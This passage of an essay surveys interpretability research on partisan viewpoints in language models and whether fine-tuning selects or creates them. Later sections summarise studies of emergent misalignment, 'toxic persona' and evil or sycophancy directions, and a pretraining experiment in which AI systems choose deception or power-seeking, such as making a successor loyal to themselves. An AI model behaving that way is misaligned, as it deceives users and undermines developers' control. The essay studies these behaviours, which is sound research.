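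Kozlowski and colleagues compared these changes with real partisan language. They trained small word models, which learn a word's meaning from the words around it, on 69 million tokens of news, podcasts and campaign emails from each side. For each of the 528 pairs of scales, they calculated how much the alignment differed between the liberal and conservative word models, and between the two personas in each language model. The two sets of differences had an average correlation of 0.64. The language models had evidently learned a pattern of associations that also exists in partisan writing, and a one-sentence prompt was enough to bring it out.

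The rearrangement also affects what a fixed probe detects. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, using uncontroversial facts and no persona. The probes were 94% to 99% accurate on new facts of the same kind. Under the conservative persona, however, they classified most controversial claims that liberals tend to believe as false, and under the liberal persona they usually did the opposite. A probe for moral acceptability changed in a similar way. The same statements produced activations on different sides of the probe's fixed boundary, depending on the persona. A partisan direction found under one prompt may likewise give misleading scores under another.

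### What a probe may be detecting

A high AUC shows that a probe can predict a label from the activations, but the label may correlate with many other properties of the text. Tam examined some of these properties with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrote each activation as a sum of at most 64 features from a learned dictionary of 32,768. At layer 18, a probe on these features had an AUC of 0.911, so they preserved most of the partisan information.

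Five of the ten features that most influenced the probe's predictions corresponded to recognisable political themes. One responded to attacks on the government over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responded to voting rights, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic. These features could represent partisan viewpoints or just subjects that one party talks about more than the other. A probe that relied on subjects would classify tweets from Congress well but would misclassify a Republican's tweet in favour of voting rights legislation.

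The probe may also recognise individual authors. Tam's example of a tweet with no partisan content is "Happy Festivus", which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, tweets every December. If one year's greeting is in the training data, a probe can classify the next year's correctly without detecting any politics. Ordinary cross-validation allows this because it divides tweets at random, and Tam does not report keeping each politician's tweets together.

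A control task can measure how much a probe relies on recognising authors. The researcher assigns each member of Congress an imaginary party by coin toss, labels all of that member's tweets with it, and trains the same kind of probe on some of them. Because the imaginary parties are random, real politics can't help to predict them. If the probe still has an AUC of 0.8 on the same members' other tweets, it must be recognising authors, and an AUC of 0.935 for the real parties is much less impressive. Kim and colleagues did a related check by shuffling the ideology scores among politicians, which reduced the best correlations to about 0.15. Their design already reduced the risk of recognising authors, because each politician appeared only once and none of the test politicians were in the probe's training data.

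Holding out topics works similarly. A probe trained on tweets about everything except guns should still separate the parties on guns if it has found a general partisan direction. Even then, the test should include some tweets in which the parties use similar words but take opposite positions.

None of these controls can show whose viewpoint the probe has found. When a model reads a Republican's tweet, its activations may represent the author's politics without the model adopting them. Kim and colleagues applied their probe to an essay in which Mistral presented both sides of the immigration debate. The scores were liberal where the essay described supporters' arguments and conservative where it described opponents' arguments. The probe was following the views under discussion, since the model's own stance would presumably not have changed between paragraphs. Hu and colleagues' design is similarly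 ambiguous. They ended each statement with "The leaning is" before reading the activation, so the probe may simply detect the label the model is about to produce.

Steering can also fail to separate a model's own position from how it labels text. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used Kim and colleagues' method to steer three models while they judged whether 240 policy statements were liberal or conservative. When steered to the left, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 usually called more of the statements conservative, as if their own position had moved left and the statements now looked further right. Llama 3.1 8B mostly called more of them liberal. In that model, the direction seems to affect the labels at least as much as the position from which the model judges. Steering also had less effect on simulated votes between Joe Biden and Donald Trump than on these judgements,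 which would be surprising if one direction controlled all of a model's politics.

### Whether the model normally uses the direction

Steering shows that a change along a direction can cause partisan text, but not that the direction causes such text when nobody intervenes. A large enough change could affect political answers through a part of the network that normally has little to do with politics. For example, *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports political bias in answers to concrete policy questions after steering along directions for emotions. A direction can therefore change political answers without representing political views.

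A direction that is easy to read doesn't necessarily affect what the model writes either. In Vicuna, the attention head that best predicted ideology was in layer 24 of 32, but Kim and colleagues found that steering the middle to last layers had almost no effect across their models. By those layers, the network may already have determined most of what it will write.

Removal is the better test of whether a model ordinarily uses a direction, because it takes away what is already there. If the model relies on the direction for party, removing it should make the answers to a prompt in a Republican's voice and one in a Democrat's voice more similar. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* describes interventions showing that a single direction for positive and negative sentiment affects how models process real text as well as artificial examples. Tam's removal results are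 too uneven to support the same conclusion about party, but they don't rule it out, since a network may represent the same information in several places.

Researchers could also limit the intervention to values that occur in ordinary text. They could take the activation for a Democrat's text and replace its score along the direction with the score from a Republican's text on the same subject, leaving everything else unchanged. If the continuation became more Republican, that would show that a difference of ordinary size is enough to affect the output. If only a much larger change had any effect, the direction would probably play a small part in the model's normal writing.

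One example from Hu and colleagues resembles what the suppression account predicts. They asked Mistral 7B whether a statement in favour of taxing the rich would have a positive or negative social impact. To see how its answer developed, they converted the activations at each layer directly into candidates for the next word. When they steered the model to the right, the leading candidate became "negative", but in the last two layers it changed to "subject", which could begin a reply that the question is subjective. The final layers seem to have replaced a partisan answer with a neutral one. However, this is a single case, and the partisan answer appeared only because of the steering.

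### Where the direction came from

Tam, Kim and colleagues, and Kozlowski and colleagues all studied tuned models, so their results can't directly show whether pretraining or fine-tuning created the directions. Some of the information almost certainly comes from pretraining, since an assistant's fine-tuning data is unlikely to cover the politics of 552 politicians and 400 news outlets. But a base model could store these facts separately, and fine-tuning could then arrange them along a single direction. Training a model to notice political questions and answer them cautiously might have that effect.

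The similarity between models also suggests that the viewpoints come from pretraining. Kozlowski and colleagues studied eight models from four companies, each of which had done its own fine-tuning. The differences between the liberal and conservative personas correlated at 0.84 on average between pairs of models. The models had probably all learned from much of the same public text, but their fine-tuning data may overlap too, especially if other language models wrote some of it.

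Only tests on the base versions can show whether the models held these viewpoints before fine-tuning. Tam later applied the direction from the tuned Llama to its base version, although the two versions may not represent political party along the same direction. Kozlowski and colleagues' results add to that doubt. If one sentence in a prompt can rearrange a model's concepts, fine-tuning that gives the model a new default persona might do so too.

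## Comparing the inside of a model before and after fine-tuning

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam used the partisan direction from the tuned Llama 3.1 8B to compare its activations with the base version's. A direction gives only a single score for each text, so to see what contributed to the scores, Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into more specific parts.

### How a sparse autoencoder describes an activation

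An activation mixes information about a text's topic, tone, grammar and much else in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate this information. It learns a set of directions, which researchers call features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers and the dictionary has three features: taxes (1, 0), courts (0, 1) and angry campaigning (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the taxes feature plus 1.6 times the courts feature. It also equals twice the angry campaigning feature, and a sparse autoencoder favours this description because it uses only one feature. If the dictionary lacked the angry campaigning feature, the same activation would appear to be about taxes and courts.

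In general, the autoencoder computes a strength zᵢ for each feature dᵢ, so that an activation h is approximately

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, the same for every text. Training adjusts the features, the constant and the rule for computing the strengths until the sum comes close to the original activation for most texts. Tam's autoencoder could use at most 64 features at once. Tam had first tried penalising large strengths without a fixed limit, but then more than 27,000 features were active for the average text, so the description was no simpler than the 4,096 numbers it replaced.

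Tam trained the autoencoder on the congressional tweets and again found five features with recognisable political themes, such as attacks on Joe Biden's administration or progressive arguments for legislation. Tam calls these the policy features.

### The same prompts in both versions

Tam ran both versions of Llama on 84 unfinished sentences about contested political issues, history, science and everyday subjects such as cooking a steak. The table compares the two versions' activations at layer 18. Positive scores are on the Republican side of the direction.

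| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest partisan score | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Different features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |
| Policy features | Active on a few prompts | Never active |

The base model's highest score came from the prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes", which names a conservative think tank. The model continued in the foundation's voice, praising free enterprise and limited government. The base model's lowest score came from a prompt about the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, which it continued using "we". The tuned model described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions.

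A range depends only on its two most extreme values, and the Heritage Foundation's score is almost five standard deviations above the base model's average. Without that prompt, the base model's standard deviation would fall to about 0.20, which is still nearly three times the tuned model's, so a single odd prompt does not explain the difference.

The evidence from the policy features is weaker. Tam gives details for two of the five. In the base model, the feature for attacks on Biden was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and one for social justice advocacy was active on six prompts. Three of those were about abortion, the ACLU and Planned Parenthood, but the others were about healthy breakfasts, saving for retirement and buying a car. Together, the two features were active in seven of 168 possible cases. In the tuned model, none of the five was active on any prompt. The change from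 rarely active to never active is real but small, and the activity on the breakfast prompt suggests that the labels fit the base model poorly.

The tuned model's average score also shows that a score may be weak evidence of a viewpoint. It was 0.169, about twice the average for Republican tweets (0.080), yet the answers were neutral. Tam found that one feature contributed more than any other on 83 of the 84 prompts, and that it responded to formal writing with numbered points and cited statistics. Republicans had posted 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam counted for this feature, so it pushes the score to the right whatever the text argues. But it added only about 0.03, while the constant b added 0.114, which Tam attributes to the average position of the congressional tweets. That explanation doesn't fit the other figures, because the average over both parties' tweets must lie between the Democratic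 average of −0.086 and the Republican average of 0.080. An autoencoder's constant can differ from the average activation because the features also contribute to every sum.

Finally, Tam steered both versions by adding single features to the activations. Both were given the prompt "DEI programs in the federal government are", where DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. The base model continued with "a joke" when the feature for attacks on Biden was added, and called the programmes a moral imperative when the feature for progressive advocacy was added. With either feature, the tuned model described what the programmes are designed to do. Cooking advice stayed the same in both versions.

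Tam concludes that post-training disconnects the partisan structure from the text the model writes but doesn't erase it. Tam describes the neutrality as a mask and says that anything that gets around the training could bring the partisan voices back. Earlier researchers had reached similar conclusions about toxic language and safety training. In one of the studies Tam cites, safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer.

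### Whether the structure is intact

Tam concludes that the base model had the partisan structure and that the tuned model still has it. The evidence for the second claim is better, because the probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets well in the tuned model, so post-training can't have removed the information about party.

The policy features also fit the suppression account, although they were inactive on the 84 short prompts. They have the same numbers and themes as those in Tam's earlier paper on the tuned model, which suggests that the dictionary also came from that model. If so, the features were active in the tuned model when it read partisan tweets. The model would then represent partisan arguments when it reads them but not when it is about to answer a neutral question, much as the suppression account predicts.

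The first part is harder to establish with this method because Tam trained the probe on the tuned model, and acknowledges that the base model's scores may have no partisan meaning. The Heritage Foundation and ACLU prompts suggest that the scores have some, but these are the two extremes out of 84 prompts. A researcher could rate the slant of all 84 continuations and check whether the ratings rise with the scores. A separate probe for the base model would be a better test.

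A direction is a list of 4,096 numbers, so it exists in any activation space of that size, even in a network that has never processed text. Its presence in both versions of the model is therefore uninformative. Fine-tuning can preserve or remove the variation of activations along the direction and its effect on the text. On these prompts, the variation fell by about 70%.

The features differ even more. On an average prompt, about 18 of the 64 active features, or 28.3%, were the same in both versions. If "structure" means the features that a prompt activates, this is hard to reconcile with an intact structure. It fits better with the two models sharing a dictionary of features but using it differently. But without a baseline, we can't tell whether 28.3% is low. The overlap might be just as small between two runs of the base model, one with the bare prompt and one with the same prompt inside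 an interview.

The format of the prompts may explain much of the difference between the two models. The tuned model often began a new sentence instead of finishing the one in the prompt, which suggests that Tam sent it the prompts as chat messages. Chat formats add the same few tokens after every message. If Tam read the activation at the last token, as with the tweets, then the base model's activations came from 84 different sentence endings and the tuned model's came from the same formatting token 84 times. That alone would make the tuned scores more alike and reduce the number of different features. Tam doesn't specify the format or the token. Reading both models at the last word of the prompt would show whether the format caused the difference.

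Tam's steering results include one figure that looks like evidence about the network but is only arithmetic. Adding a feature changed the partisan score by exactly the same amount in both versions, and Tam takes this to mean that the tuned model's representation still moves while its text no longer follows. But if ω is the partisan direction and α the strength of the push, the new score is

(h + αdᵢ)·ω = h·ω + α(dᵢ·ω)

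The change, α(dᵢ·ω), doesn't contain h, so it has to be the same for every prompt and every model, as Tam also points out. To find out whether the tuned model blocks the push, researchers would have to measure the score again several layers later. If the change had disappeared by then, the network would have corrected its representation. If it remained, the disconnection would be closer to the output.

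### Why one feature failed where the whole direction worked

The tuned model was hard to steer with single features, but in *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam pushed the same model's activations along the whole direction at the same layer, and it wrote partisan text. So the connection from the direction to the text must be at least partly intact.

The size of the push may explain part of the difference. At the greatest strength, 6, pushing along the feature for attacks on Biden moved the partisan score by 1.46, while pushing along the whole direction moved it by 12. Most of the single feature's push is therefore not along the partisan direction. Even so, 1.46 is more than three times the range of the tuned model's scores in the comparison above, so a large change in score is not enough to produce partisan text. Tam scaled the pushes in the earlier experiment to each activation's length, which makes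 them hard to compare with these. A fixed push of 6 is 30% of an activation with a length of 20 but 10% of one with a length of 60.

A single feature also captures little of what the model represents about party. Tam steered with two policy features, one for each side. Steering along the whole direction changes many features at once, as well as anything the dictionary misses. The dictionary does miss some information, since the probe on its features was slightly less accurate than the probe on the full activations.

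The prompts may have differed as well. In the earlier experiment, the tuned model finished the sentences even when Tam removed the direction instead of adding to it, so it seems to have been completing plain text outside a chat. Marks and colleagues report that tuned models write much as base models do when given plain text. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued with the settings of a programming file, as if the sentence had come from one, instead of writing a poem. If Tam used plain text in one experiment and a chat in the other, the tuned model may have resisted single features because it was answering as the Assistant.

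In that case, post-training tied neutrality to a speaker and a setting, and partisan features might still affect the text normally elsewhere. Researchers could test this by steering both versions with single features, the whole direction and random directions at the same strength, in both formats. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam steered with the whole direction but printed none of the resulting text. A simpler test would be to start the tuned model's answer with a few partisan words, such as "be a disaster", and check whether the model continues in that voice.

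Tam also warns that the result may not hold for other models, since developers use different data and methods. Some train for a distinctive editorial voice, which could leave a very different pattern than training for neutrality does.

### Harmful characters and other traits

Research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful, offers a more complete example of fine-tuning strengthening something already in the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They looked for what had changed inside the model using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data.

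"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" measured each feature's average strength on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features that increased most. It then steered with each of these and selected the ten that controlled harmful answers most strongly. The strongest of the ten was most active on pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters, so the paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made harmful answers less common. In the main comparison, this feature increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one.

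The feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were incorrect, but harmful answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. At 5%, testing the model's answers alone would not have revealed the change.

Several of the other features involved sarcasm. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction more than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and also gave more absurd answers. This fits the idea that fine-tuning makes a model draw more on a mixture of characters, some malicious and others joking. No model's pattern of harmful behaviour matched a single feature.

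The change was also easy to reverse. After GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its harmful answers, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. It had apparently returned to its usual character but kept some of the narrow habit it had learned.

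Wang and colleagues also cite evidence from reinforcement learning. A model trained on finished answers might copy a harmful character piece by piece, because the answers contain a lot of information. Reinforcement learning provides only a score for each answer, yet it still made a reasoning model broadly harmful. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the character is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

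The before-and-after comparison covers only the additional fine-tuning, because OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-4o model that Wang and colleagues started with. An autoencoder trained on pretraining text also has no feature for a concept that never occurs in that text, so it would have to represent the concept with existing features or leave it out. Wang and colleagues expected the fine-tuning to change the network little because it was brief, and they note that longer training might require other tools.

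Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a similar result for evil, flattery and making up facts. The researchers subtracted a model's average activation when it was not showing a trait from its average when it was. The resulting direction became active when a system prompt encouraged the trait, and the researchers could use it to predict which training data would strengthen the trait. They also added the direction to the activations during fine-tuning on harmful data, which made the models less likely to acquire the trait because the weights no longer had to change to supply it.

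If prompts and training move a model along the same direction, training can bring out a trait without creating it, as the selection account requires. But the two models in the study, versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, had already been through post-training, so their directions may have formed after pretraining. Marks and colleagues add that the direction for evil can be broken down into features such as insults, manipulation and conspiracy theories, all of which are active on examples in pretraining data.

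None of these traits is a political viewpoint, but the same method could be used to study one. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on right-leaning economics. Researchers could find a partisan direction in Gemma's activations before that training, then measure whether the training shifts the activations along that direction on questions about criminal justice. A shift would support selection. If the answers changed but the activations did not shift, either the fine-tuning worked some other way or the researchers had picked the wrong direction.

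### The Assistant before it was an assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, took a direction found in tuned models and tested it in base models, the step missing from the work on persona vectors. They had three tuned models answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as lawyer, poet, ghost and prophet, and averaged the activations for each role. The averages differed mainly along a line from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the models' ordinary Assistant lay at the consultant end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles.

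The Assistant's neutrality on politics may be part of its character, without a separate mechanism that blocks partisan text. In Gemma 2 27B, the traits closest to the Assistant included "moderate" and "calm", and in Llama 3.3 70B they included "diplomatic". In both models, "zealot" was among the roles least similar to the Assistant.

Steering along the axis can also change the views a model expresses, even when the prompt asks for a persona with different views. When a prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to write as an author who wanted to subjugate women, the model suggested limiting their participation in politics. When it was steered towards the Assistant, it wrote about education and training for women. When told to be an extremist environmentalist, it suggested sabotage before steering and boycotts afterwards.

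Lu and colleagues tested what the axis represents before post-training by taking it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and adding it to the base versions. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When more of the axis was added, the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, wrote less often about a religious or spiritual purpose, and described themselves as friendlier and kinder. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters in the base model and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, later.

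The researchers also fed the tuned Gemma model's role-playing answers into the base model. The main directions of variation between roles were nearly identical in the two versions. Since the base model was only processing text it had been given, this shows that it can distinguish the characters. The evidence that the axis affects what it writes comes from the steering experiment.

This result is better evidence for selection than Tam's because the direction had a recognisable effect in the base models themselves, whereas Tam's result relies on scores from the wrong model. But selection alone doesn't fully explain it, since the base models' version of the axis pointed to human professionals and the tuned Assistant is a computer program. A developer who gave the Assistant unusual political opinions could be adding them to a character that otherwise existed before fine-tuning.

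Lu and colleagues also found that tuned models can move away from the Assistant without anyone changing their activations. Conversations about coding kept the models near it, while emotional conversations and discussions about the model's own awareness moved them away. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. They describe post-training as only loosely tying a model to its default persona. If so, surveys made up of short, factual questions probably test models in the setting where their default viewpoint is most stable.

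### Agreeing with a stated opinion

A tuned model's answer can also depend on the user's opinion. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible. They used science questions that the tuned Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after a user endorsed a wrong answer.

Their method replaces one head's output in the prompt with the opinion by its output in the prompt without it, and measures how far the correct answer recovers. Let D be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. The effect of a head is

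(D after the replacement − D with the opinion) / (D without the opinion − D with the opinion)

An effect of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. For example, if D is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and −1.4 after the replacement, the replacement recovers 0.6 of the 6-point drop, so the effect is 0.1.

Some heads in earlier layers carried the user's opinion, and some in later layers retrieved an answer, whether or not the user gave an opinion. Replacing the outputs of four early heads reduced the rate of agreement with the wrong answer from 100% to 13.5%. The same early heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, so they were not just copying a word.

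The researchers then repeated the analysis on the base model. Seven of its ten strongest early heads were also among the tuned model's ten strongest, as were nine of its ten strongest late heads. The late heads had almost the same average effect in both models (0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the tuned one). The tuned model's ten strongest early heads already carried a stated answer in the base model, but post-training more than doubled their average effect, from 0.051 to 0.116.

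Picking the heads with the strongest effects in the tuned model somewhat exaggerates the difference from the base model, because some of those heads will rank highly by chance. But across all the early heads, effects in the tuned model also rose by about 1.33 for each unit of effect in the base model, and the late heads showed no such increase. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain the amplification.

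The base model may have been doing something slightly different from agreeing with a user. With a base model, "I believe" doesn't clearly refer to a user, so for this comparison the researchers replaced the opinion with the bare statement "The answer is", followed by a letter, and gave both models that wording. A model that repeats an answer already stated in a document is predicting consistent text. Post-training may have turned that tendency into agreement with a person.

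Chen, Ying and colleagues, unlike Tam, measured the same components in both versions by their effect on each version's output. They found that an existing mechanism had become stronger after fine-tuning, and found no new mechanism or disconnected viewpoint. The questions were about scientific facts, so the result doesn't show that the same heads make a model adopt a user's politics. But it does make more plausible Tam's concern that a tuned model could resume a partisan voice once a conversation reveals the user's party.

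### Features that seem new

Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which autoencoders trained on a base model also worked well on its tuned version, which suggests that most features survive post-training. They caution that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, because researchers can look up the human text that activates them. Features that post-training built from scratch might correspond to nothing in that text. Marks and colleagues compare this to the streetlight effect, in which people search only where it is easiest to look.

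Researchers have developed crosscoders to look for what an ordinary autoencoder may miss. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both the base and tuned models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025). If a feature's direction in the base model has zero length, the feature contributes nothing there and counts as exclusive to the tuned model. A feature counts as shared if its directions in both models have substantial length.

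A feature can appear exclusive to the tuned model without being new. Suppose the base model represents a neutral summary of a policy dispute with two features, "encyclopaedia" and "politics", while the tuned model uses a single "balanced answer" feature. The crosscoder may then list "balanced answer" as exclusive to the tuned model, although the base model could represent the same thing by combining its two features. The paper warns of this kind of error. It would make a viewpoint that fine-tuning had selected look like one it had taught.

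Crosscoders can also understate the differences between models. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the standard design tends to learn shared features even where the models differ. The paper's alternative divides the dictionary in advance into features for one model, features for the other and shared features, and it isolates exclusive features better. But training is likely to fill the places reserved for exclusive features, so the number found depends partly on the design.

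*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also reserves part of the dictionary for describing the difference between the models' activations. The paper tests the method on ten models with known narrow fine-tuning, including several with emergent misalignment and one whose fine-tuning involved abortion in Kansas. For all ten, the method finds a feature that explains the trained behaviour and can reproduce it through steering. The best earlier method in the comparison succeeds for six.

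Such a feature identifies something that fine-tuning changed, but not necessarily something it created. If fine-tuning pushes activations along a direction that already existed, the push is a difference between the models and could appear in the reserved part of the dictionary. Emergent misalignment can therefore look like a feature specific to the fine-tuned model in one analysis and like a character from pretraining in another, and both descriptions may be accurate.

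Researchers could test whether an apparently new feature is really new by adding it to the base model's activations, as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis. If the base model then wrote neutral policy summaries, it must already have been able to use that direction to produce a neutral voice. If nothing recognisable happened, the feature might be new, or the base model might represent the same voice along another direction. Researchers could check the second possibility by giving the base model both encyclopaedia articles and partisan articles about politics, and training a probe on its activations to distinguish them.

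## Changing the text a model is pretrained on

If a viewpoint is latent in a base model, the model must have learned it from its pretraining text. The most direct test is to change that text and see whether the viewpoint becomes harder to produce by fine-tuning.

Because such experiments are costly, some researchers have started by measuring the politics of the pretraining collections that are public.

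### The politics of open training data

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open models. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with non-political documents counted as neutral. On web documents that people had also labelled, this method found 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones. On news articles, it found only 59% and 75%. Because it misses more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, it probably underestimates how far the data leans left.

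Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the data's stance is

(S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1 to 1. For the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European voting advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording and the instructions. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the two sets of stances across the eight issues.

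| Training data | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, pretraining | OLMo 3 7B, base | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3, end of pretraining | OLMo 3 7B, base | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| SFT data | OLMo 3 7B after SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| DPO data | OLMo 3 7B after DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |
| RefinedWeb, pretraining | Falcon2 11B | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
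| The Pile, pretraining | Pythia 12B | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |

Left-leaning and right-leaning text are both well represented in OLMo's pretraining data, Dolma 3. About one document in 46 leans right, so the base model had plenty of text to learn conservative opinions from. Right-leaning text is much rarer in the SFT data. OLMo's stances had the same direction before and after post-training and differed mainly in strength.

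Ceron and colleagues stress that these correlations don't establish a cause. They also cover only eight issues, and a general lean to the left can produce most of the correlation. If the training data supported all the left-wing policies equally and opposed all the right-wing ones equally, and the model did too, the correlation would be exactly 1, even if the model had learned nothing about any particular issue. The match on law and order is slightly more specific, since both the documents and the models generally had weak stances on it.

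The pretraining collections also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. If a model's stances correlate at 0.92 with its own pretraining data, and that data correlates at 0.96 with another collection, the model must correlate at 0.77 or more with that other collection, even without training on it. The correlations also can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, because the data for both mostly lean the same way. A model whose SFT data leaned the opposite way from its pretraining data would be more informative.

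### Further training on partisan text

An older experiment changed the data directly. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size. Three came from news outlets and three from the discussion site Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each. The researchers then gave the models the Political Compass Test. RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, had to complete the sentence "I … with this statement", and its score depended on whether words like "agree" were more probable than words like "disagree".

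Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest change was in RoBERTa's score on the social scale, which went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most of the changes were small. On the economic scale, RoBERTa's score moved by an average of 0.90 points after training on news and 0.61 after training on Reddit posts. Both averages are smaller than the average effect of reversing one extreme answer under the scoring rule that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed.

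The partisan versions also behaved differently after identical fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues trained four versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. On hate speech against Black people, the two left-leaning versions scored 89.8 and 89.9, and the two right-leaning versions 88.0 and 88.8. On misinformation, each side's versions were better at catching false claims from the other side's media. These differences were measured without the Political Compass, though they may partly reflect which subjects and groups each collection of pretraining text discusses.

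This training was fine-tuning by the definition used here, but it is unclear whether it taught the models viewpoints or selected them. GPT-2 had learned from web pages, which would have included partisan writing. More text of the same kind would increase the weight of speakers it could already imitate, as in the mixture formula, but would also contain some new material. When Feng and colleagues split the collections into text from before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, the later text usually moved models further from the centre, and it must have included arguments that nobody had made before.

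Training RoBERTa on more partisan text, and for longer, did not push it to the ends of either scale. This limit would appear if training only reweighted viewpoints the model already held, but also if the model learned its politics entirely from these collections, so the result doesn't distinguish selection from new learning. Distinguishing them would require a comparison that includes a model that had never been trained on such text.

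### Adding and removing stories about AI

The closest experiment to date is about the behaviour of AI systems rather than politics. Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including stories about machines that deceive people or refuse to be shut down. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on such text makes it more likely to act that way. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then trained them on another 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a stage known as midtraining.

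One model got ordinary data. For another, a filter removed most documents about AI, including those about fictional robots with bad intentions. The removed documents made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. Two more models got the ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots. One model's artificial documents described AI systems that chose a harmful action, and the other's described AI systems that considered a harmful action but rejected it.

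Each of the 4,174 test questions placed the model in the role of an AI assistant and offered two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action.

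| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to new situations. The filtered model still chose the harmful action fairly often, although its training data contained little about AI of any kind. It could have learned about people who lie or seek power from the rest of that data. Removing one kind of speaker doesn't remove a trait that other speakers share, and the same would be true of many political opinions.

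All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, but the difference from pretraining remained. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AI. However, the safety examples in post-training were mostly about requests for dangerous or toxic material, while the test questions were about deception and power, so examples closer to the test might have removed the difference.

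After post-training, the model pretrained on extra stories about harmful AI chose harmful actions less often than the model pretrained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that more pretraining data about a behaviour can make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. A model that represents a viewpoint clearly may be easier to train towards or away from it. If so, deleting one party's arguments from the pretraining data could make it harder for a developer to train a neutral model.

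### Writing a persona into the pretraining data

Minder and colleagues went further with Synthetic Persona Pretraining, which adds one complete, consistent speaker to the pretraining data. If an ordinary assistant is a combination of many speakers, as the recombination account holds, it may inherit values that no developer intended. Adding this speaker is meant to leave post-training with less to combine.

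The researchers started with a list of principles in numbered articles, which they call a constitution. Another language model read part of a pretraining document and wrote a short first-person comment on it, based on the constitution and often citing its articles. Software inserted the comment where the model had stopped reading, after a marker that signals a change of speaker. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the training data. They appeared in about a tenth of documents, including every one that a classifier rated as harmful.

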